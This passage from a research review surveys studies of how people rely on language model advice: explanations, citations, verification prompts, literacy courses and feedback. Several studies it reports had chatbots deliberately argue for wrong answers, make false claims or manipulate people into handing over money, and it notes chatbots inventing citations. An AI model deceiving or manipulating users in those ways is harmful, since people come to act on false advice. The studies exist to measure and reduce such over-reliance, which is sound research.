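*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a plain answer with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

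Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors.

Radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning, but only in comparison with a list of five diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of those that came as a plain answer, depending on whether the brief explanation in the answer was correct. With the list, they followed a wrong first suggestion 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. The researchers suggest that such a list can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

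Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made its advice more accurate, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%. That increase could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. When the researchers compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison left out the cases in which the format most affected GPT-4's answer, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

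### Why explanations help in some tasks

The table compares how people handled advice with and without a language model's explanation. The visual puzzles also include heatmaps, and the radiology row uses the step-by-step format. For the puzzles and the LSAT, people count as rejecting wrong advice only if they then chose the right answer.

| Task | Followed right advice, answer only | Followed right advice, with explanation | Rejected wrong advice, answer only | Rejected wrong advice, with explanation |
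|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 67% | 78% | 22% | 17% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 62% | 34% | 34% |
| LSAT questions | 63% | 89% | 28% | 48% |
| Radiology | 81–90% | 91–94% | 69–75% | 70% |

Only the LSAT explanations clearly improved both. Differences in the effort of checking could plausibly explain this. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. Someone who doesn't know how much water skin contains can check an explanation only for contradictions. The visual puzzles also contained everything needed, but students had to match sentences to shapes, much as people in the maze study had to match written moves to a maze. Cohen and colleagues likewise suggest that explanations may work better when they take the same form as the task.

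The account could also explain why ChatGPT's explanations of the LSAT questions helped more than the experts' did, since students rated them clearer (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5). But it was applied to these results in hindsight, and none of the later experiments was designed to vary only how hard an explanation was to check. The LSAT also resembles the reading tasks that Vasconcelos and colleagues gave as examples of where written explanations save little effort. The experiments differed in their models, participants and quality of explanations, and any of these could matter as much as the effort of checking.

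Readers' knowledge also affects what they can check. A radiologist can compare GPT-4's reasoning with the scan, which may be why the radiologists rejected most wrong advice even without an explanation. The tenant has no such training, but she can check the model's answer against her lease.

### Sources that exist, support the claim and get opened

A citation protects the tenant from a chatbot's mistake only if the source exists and is relevant to the claim, and she reads it. Suppose the chatbot tells her to give one month's notice and cites official guidance. The cited page may not exist, or it may describe a different kind of tenancy. It may also state that the notice period depends on the contract, in which case opening it would let her correct the chatbot's mistake.

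Chatbots have often cited sources that do not exist or do not support their claims. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references, and an evaluation of AI search engines whose answers frequently contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Their own experiment used links from the AI search engine Perplexity, which were all real and relevant and led to mostly accurate pages. The benefit they found therefore applies to good sources, and bad ones could do harm.

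People may trust a citation without reading it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites experimental research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the claim. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also said that having sources at all made an answer more credible, and 29 of them said they had gone against answers that had none. The researchers had added links to right and wrong answers equally often, so a missing link did not indicate an error. When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though fewer people agreed with the chatbot.

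Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened one for all four answers that had them. People opened a link for 26% of the answers that had one. When the chatbot was wrong, those who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% for answers without links. People decided for themselves whether to click, so part of the difference may be that careful people click more.

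### Putting the evidence in front of the user

If effort is what stops people from checking, they should read more evidence when it is easier to reach. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, placed it inside the task window. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw a verdict from a small language model, its certainty and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. (A doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence.)

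In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three participants opened none. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score in words. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. In all three groups, d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, was about 1.

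The explanations did affect how much people read. By Warren and colleagues' measure, people without an explanation opened 83% of the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. An explanation can therefore replace checking, as the diagram of scored arguments did in the earlier experiment on medical questions. Here, though, people who read less did about as well. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less.

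This experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. It also doesn't show that people read them because they were in the window. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable, and participants had few other ways to judge a claim. Some guessed at a document's reliability from whether it contained statistics. A fairer test of convenience would give one group links to the documents and show another group the same documents in the window.

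More detailed evidence can also fail to change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that splits a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. In a study, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, using this tool and using ordinary citations. The tool lowered their trust in the model, but they changed the text no more than they did with ordinary citations.

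Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and the effort of rewriting. If so, the effort of checking is only part of the problem, because someone who finds that a claim lacks support still has to find out what is true and write it. But they measured reliance by how many characters people changed, which doesn't show how many errors remained, since changing a single number can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

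### Citations and checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin studied ordinary chatbot use rather than an experiment, where participants know that someone is studying their answers. They examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations between 2023 and 2025. Users had shared these conversations publicly or agreed to their collection. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

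Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The tenant's chatbot would fall into the larger group if it wrote "according to tenancy law" without a link. The 31.9% is probably too high, because a small manual check found that only 67% of the phrases the software flagged were appeals to authority. Correcting for this gives about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address.

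The share of answers with links is also uncertain because saved conversations do not always keep everything that appeared on the screen. Only 0.5% of answers in the Perplexity records contained a web address, even though Perplexity is built around showing sources. Users may therefore have seen many more links than the records preserved.

In 28.7% of the pairs, the user visibly questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

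In the other 71.3% of replies, users moved on without comment, but some may have checked the answer first. The records do not include clicks on links or searches elsewhere, so a tenant who read her lease, found that the chatbot was right and moved on would count as accepting its answer. The researchers also did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the 28.7% figure does not show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong.

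The odds that users asked for support for an answer, instead of accepting it, were about 1.7 times as high when the answer contained a web address. Links may encourage these requests, or people who care about evidence may be more likely to get answers with links. Expressions of uncertainty had a much weaker association with these requests, with odds 1.1 times as high.

### Conversational style and verification buttons

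Developers could also build a check into the chatbot. Liao and Sundar tested this in their Penn State experiment, which also found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more. McVerry reports that 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each asked it one question and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers suggest that a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

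Participants saw one of four designs: a small icon warning of possible errors, a button they had to press to verify the answer before going on, a button they could press if they wanted to, or none of these. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to verify the answer, not among those who saw only the icon. People who verified were also less likely to believe the false claims. Nearly half of participants verified the answer when they had the option, a higher rate than for links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because pressing a button takes less effort than reading a web page.

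The people who chose to press the optional button may already have been more doubtful. The required button avoids this problem, but McVerry does not report the results for that button separately. All the participants received false information, so the results could also reflect general caution rather than better judgement.

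## Courses and tutorials on how language models fail

Someone who has learned how chatbots go wrong can use that knowledge with any of them, including those without a verification button. General AI literacy teaches how language models work and why they make mistakes. The tenant might learn that a chatbot predicts likely text and can therefore invent a legal rule that sounds right. Onboarding teaches where one model errs on one task. She might learn that her chatbot explains deposits well but is often wrong about notice periods.

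Like a standing disclaimer, a general lesson about model errors may prompt the tenant to check answers, but it doesn't help her decide which ones to doubt. If she learns that the model is less reliable on notice periods, she knows to check that answer. A model's overall accuracy doesn't identify the doubtful answers either, and it is hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on a standard test would mean to an everyday user, and suggest that literacy courses explain in plain terms how a model is likely to behave.

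### Lessons on one model's errors

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) produced onboarding lessons automatically in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their experiments date from the GPT-3.5 era, but later research builds on the method.

They first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. A program then placed the examples in an embedding space, where similar examples lie close together, and searched it for regions in which people relied on the AI wrongly. For each region it considered two rules, "use the AI" and "ignore the AI", and calculated how much people would gain by following the rule instead of their habits:

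gain = Σ (loss with present habits − loss under the rule)

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the gain is the number of mistakes the rule would prevent across all the examples in the region, minus the number it would cause. Suppose people usually ignore the AI on 100 similar questions and get 60 right, while the AI gets 80 right. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 20. The program kept a region if its gain was large enough, it was neither too small nor too large, and one rule suited most of its examples.

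Next, a language model described each region in words, using 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The program looked for the outside example that best fitted the description and the inside example that fitted it worst, and the language model revised the description to account for both. For one set of road images, the first description mentioned a highway at night, and two revisions added that the road was empty.

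Finally, people took the lessons, starting with a card of general facts about the AI, including its average accuracy and that of people working alone. Then, for each region, they tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read the rule and its description.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw the relevant rule beside each example as they worked.

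| Condition | Correct, traffic lights | Correct, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules shown during the task | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, lessons and rules | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on the traffic lights, and people who took them did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. They also chose the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% without lessons, so the improvement did not come from general caution. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 outperformed the participants by too much for lessons to help, and that its explanations often included signs of doubt already. Everyone had read the card, so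 the experiment measured the effect of the lessons beyond that of the card.

### Why onboarding failed with a language model

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. One possibility was that a language model's errors are too scattered to teach. They judged whether a group of questions was worth a lesson by two measures:

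coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group of problems counted as a teachable weakness if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least a third of the group wrong. In a collection of school mathematics problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%, so someone who had learned it perfectly would still have no warning of almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Lessons of this kind may become less useful as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

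The lessons may also have described the weaknesses badly. Stringham and colleagues scored automatic descriptions from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the known weak groups. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25 on any set of errors, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Simply asking GPT-4o what the errors had in common usually worked better, but its averages ranged from 2.17 to 4.47.

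Stringham and colleagues also questioned measuring success by whether people answer correctly, since a person may learn that the AI is weak on a question and still not know the answer herself. They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and reconsidered the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail.

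This study had no control group, and people may have done better partly because they saw the questions twice. The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit.

Better predictions would not necessarily lead to better answers either. Mozannar and colleagues' participants got only 53% of exam questions right on their own. If they did about as well on a group of questions where the AI was right two thirds of the time, a lesson that taught them to ignore the AI there would lower their scores. The lesson would help only if they could look up the answer or ask someone who knew, as the tenant can by reading her lease.

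### Short lessons on how AI works

General literacy lessons are easier to produce because one lesson can apply to many models. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, propose making calibrated trust an explicit goal of such teaching. They argue that pupils need to understand how a system works before they can judge when to rely on it, but report no experiment that tests this.

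Existing experiments have produced conflicting results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning people that an AI does worse on data unlike what it has seen before reduced over-reliance. They went on to study literacy lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute literacy text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 result concerned a language model.

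Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a similar text about ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their final year of high school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or the same introduction followed by a lesson on how it predicts text, with examples of its mistakes and advice on using it. The students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight mathematics puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

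| Text | Used right answers | Used wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Introduction and lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

(The last two columns are rough calculations from the group averages.)

The lesson significantly reduced students' use of ChatGPT's right answers, but not of its wrong ones. It made students more cautious and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time and the students had behaved the same way, those who took the lesson would have chosen correctly whether to use its answer 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the others.

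Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students would then have used fewer of its wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. But they did use somewhat fewer wrong answers, and with 36 students the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. Students who took longer over ChatGPT's answers also used fewer of them, whether the answers were right or wrong, which fits a general aversion. The researchers also left out five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, which may have made the two groups less comparable.

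The students who took the lesson said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. They may have already known that it makes mistakes, in which case telling them again did not give them a new way to find those mistakes.

A lesson can also teach people which questions not to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about health questions. Both made people less inclined than a control group to ask ChatGPT the riskier questions, but no less inclined to ask the safer ones. This effect was more selective than the one Puppart and Aru found, but the study measured only what people said they would do.

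### Playing the part of a model in training

In LLMimic, a tutorial lasting about 15 minutes, people play the role of a language model to learn how one is trained. They guess the next word in a text, imitate sample answers to questions and pick which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. A score changes with each choice, and brief notes explain ideas such as hallucination. Some examples concern persuasion and manipulation.

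Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to a tutorial called LLMimic or a video on the history of AI. The LLMimic group rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.22 compared with 51.44 out of 70 on a ten-question scale. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 with LLMimic and from 4.91 to 4.54 with the video, and the two falls did not differ significantly.

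Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason or book a featured hotel. LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). In the control group, 32.4% of those asked for money agreed to pay. The same odds ratio would lower that share to about 22%, which is a drop of about a third rather than 42%.

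Neither literacy scores nor trust explained the effect. People with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade, so a rise in the score is poor evidence that a course will change behaviour. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than others did.

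LLMimic also made people less likely to donate to the charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge it seems to build general resistance to persuasion, good or bad. There were some signs of discernment, since among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the control group did and less to the chatbot with no cause. But these comparisons cover only the people the chatbot had persuaded, and everyone knew the money was not real. The experiment also had no right answers, so it measured susceptibility to persuasion rather than over-reliance.

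### Trained doctors and planted errors

In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, much longer training did not protect the 44 doctors from bad advice. The doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

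Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned half of the doctors to a control group, which received recommendations without errors. For the other half, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning, using a rubric similar to the one in the 2026 trial of colour ratings.

| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct first-choice diagnosis |
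|---|---|---|
| No errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Adjusted difference | −14.0 points | −18.3 points |

The scores are averages over all six vignettes. If the errors lowered scores only in the vignettes where they appeared, the adjusted drop in those vignettes was about 28 points.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but not what effect the training had. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. All the doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had also been trained, so that trial cannot show the effect of training either.

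Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect resembles that of any wrong information. A doctor would probably also do worse after reading a mistaken laboratory report or a colleague's wrong opinion. The trial cannot rule this out, because no doctors received the same errors from another source. It also had no group without advice. The 14-point difference is between doctors given flawed advice and doctors given correct advice, so it combines any harm from the errors with the loss of whatever help the correct recommendations gave. The doctors who saw errors may have done worse than they would have done alone, or they may have gained less than those who saw only correct advice.

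A wrong diagnosis harms a patient even if a colleague could have made the same mistake, but the objection does bear on what to teach. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that uniform scepticism is the wrong response. The German research centre TRR 318 reports supporting evidence from a study by its members Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. They had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Urging the participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

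Medical students also noticed when AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than those 94 did.

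On average the students improved, especially those who had done poorly at first, who also had the most room to improve. All 185 had heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show the lecture's effect, just as the doctors' trial can't show the effect of their course. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding practice cases and a discussion led by teachers.

### A test two days later

To find out whether training works in ordinary use, researchers need an untrained control group, a measure of what people do and a test some time after the course. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) used all three in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. They ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school and tested the pupils two days later, along with classes that had not attended.

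The workshop explained how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it and revised it if necessary. In a later test, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not used for practice. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed.

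| What pupils did | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts, but not significantly fewer complete ones. A rough calculation from the acceptance rates gives a d′ of 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it, which suggests that attendees were better at telling good prompts from bad as well as more cautious. But the difference between the two drops was not significant, so the evidence for better discrimination is weaker than the evidence for caution. Prompt quality made more difference to how accurately attendees judged the chatbot's answers, and their final answers scored modestly higher. Their questionnaire scores on AI and on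 awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict any of these results.

The workshop may have worked better than Puppart and Aru's text because pupils practised what to do about a poor answer. But the two experiments differed in length, age group and task, and Clerc and colleagues mainly measured how pupils questioned the chatbot, not how often they accepted a wrong answer. They also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. Existing differences between the classes, or absences among weaker pupils, could explain part of the result.

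Two days is also too short to show whether the habits last. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes courses that expose students to AI failures so that they learn to resist them, similar to lessons that prepare people for misinformation. Resistance to misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder. The evidence that students became more willing to question AI comes from informal classroom observation. In the proposed test, researchers would randomly assign people to this kind of course, a course that only teaches facts, or no course, then observe how they actually use AI after a delay.

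## Learning from feedback on the AI's answers

A course has to describe a chatbot's mistakes in advance, but people can also learn about them from experience if they find out which answers were right. If the tenant asks ten questions about her tenancy and later finds that four answers were wrong, she has good reason to check the next one.

### How people learn an adviser's reliability

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied this kind of learning with a simulated AI. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had been correct. The colours always had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by learning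 how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

| Confidence scores | Correct, first 10 rounds | Correct, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with two quantities that change as a person learns. One is her general trust in the AI, b, and the other is how much weight she gives its confidence, w. When the AI states a confidence of c, she puts the chance that it is right at v:

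ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

She then learns the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to her error:

change in b = α_b × (g − v)

change in w = α_w × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set how much one result changes a participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Participants started with an average b of about 0.6 and w of about 0.7, so they would have estimated that an answer the AI gave with 90% confidence had about an 89% chance of being right. With the learning rates of the group whose AI was overconfident, one wrong answer at that confidence would lower the estimate to 82%.

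Reversed scores were much harder to learn. By the end, 44% of people shown reversed scores still had not learned to use the scores, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

To learn this way, a person has to see the outcome and connect it with the advice. The tenant may not hear from her landlord for weeks, and by then she may have forgotten what the chatbot told her. If she used it to write a letter asking for her deposit back and the landlord refuses, she cannot tell whether the letter was bad or the landlord was stubborn.

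People can also learn the wrong lesson from a late result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made up to seven decisions before seeing the final result. Their scores depended mostly on when they sent aircraft to defend, but after a bad round they often kept their defence the same and attacked later. No group got feedback after each decision, and players could see a running score, so the study does not show how much the delay contributed to this mistake.

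### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on learning from feedback with language models. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

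The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a track record. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. People in the feedback groups learned the right answer after each conversation.

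The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | People | Adviser | Feedback | Average first confidence | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Language model | yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | Language model | no | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Language model | yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
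| 3 | 97 | Language model | no | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 | Language model | yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | 123 | Person | yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed a language model with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no significant difference. The gap between 48% and 38% in experiment 3 could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the adviser that was always wrong.

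In experiment 3, the adviser's last argument was always for a wrong answer, against a right one that the participant had been very sure of, so anyone who followed it was making a mistake. Feedback made people less likely to follow an adviser with a bad record (21% instead of 48%) and more likely to follow one with a good record (67% instead of 38%). Averaged over both advisers, people followed the wrong advice about as often with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). They had learned how reliable the adviser was in general, which did not help them recognise a rare mistake by a reliable one.

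Another 217 people in experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed hints from an adviser with a good record and 6% followed those from one with a bad record. People therefore seem to learn whether the adviser's choice is a useful clue even without a conversation.

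Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it when they see errors. In experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with GPT-5 in the first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any track record. After four right answers, this share rose to 90%, but the rise was not significant. The rise was larger, from 74% to 90%, in a comparison that better matched the share of true arguments.

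People who were unsure of their own answer were easier to persuade. In Experiment 1, which used the questions participants were least sure about, 61% were still persuaded by a language model that had just been wrong four times in a row. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a language model would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they held with 50% confidence, and 60% out of one they held with 90% confidence. Confidence made less difference among people who started with a wrong answer, where the estimates were 83% at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%.

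Confidence therefore gives some protection to right answers, but it is unreliable, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

Even without feedback, participants noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, they accepted 81% of the right answers that the language model argued for and 48% of the wrong ones. But those who had resisted several wrong answers were no more wary of the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In experiment 1, people who did get feedback rated the reliability of the adviser that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it.

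Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record made people more likely to adopt GPT-5's answer but made no significant difference for human advisers. The human advisers, however, were other participants, not experts. They argued for answers they had not chosen, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

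People may also have been better at judging the human advisers' arguments. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, while human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%. These rates give a d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, of 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.83 for human advisers. The difference was not significant.

These experiments may overstate how easily a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make false claims. Participants also earned nothing extra for right answers.

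### Feedback combined with payment

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, offered both feedback and payment. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

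In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. Access also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%.

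In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| Result | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
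| Solved a puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.)

People followed more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious. By a rough calculation, d′, the measure of that ability, rose from 0.31 to 1.22, while c, the measure of caution, changed only from −1.00 to −0.81. The benefit should therefore remain when the AI is usually right. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would solve 77% of the puzzles with payment and feedback and 65% without. However, people given payment and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

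Everyone in the treatment group got both payment and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Learning the chatbot's record probably explains little of the improvement. Its errors were random, so people could not use its past answers to predict which later ones would be wrong. Knowing that it often erred could only have made them more cautious in general. Participants more likely improved by working harder on the puzzles, since they also solved many more without the chatbot. Payment could have motivated them, and feedback could have shown them that the obvious answers were wrong.

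Payment alone helped only a little in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, but thinking harder seldom helps people remember details such as the colour of a costume. It can help them solve a puzzle, so payment might help more with that kind of task.

### Practice questions, planted errors and track records

Outside experiments, chatbot users seldom learn the right answer straight away. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may come late and depend on many other factors, and that some questions never get a definite answer. Developers or employers who want people to learn from feedback therefore have to supply it.

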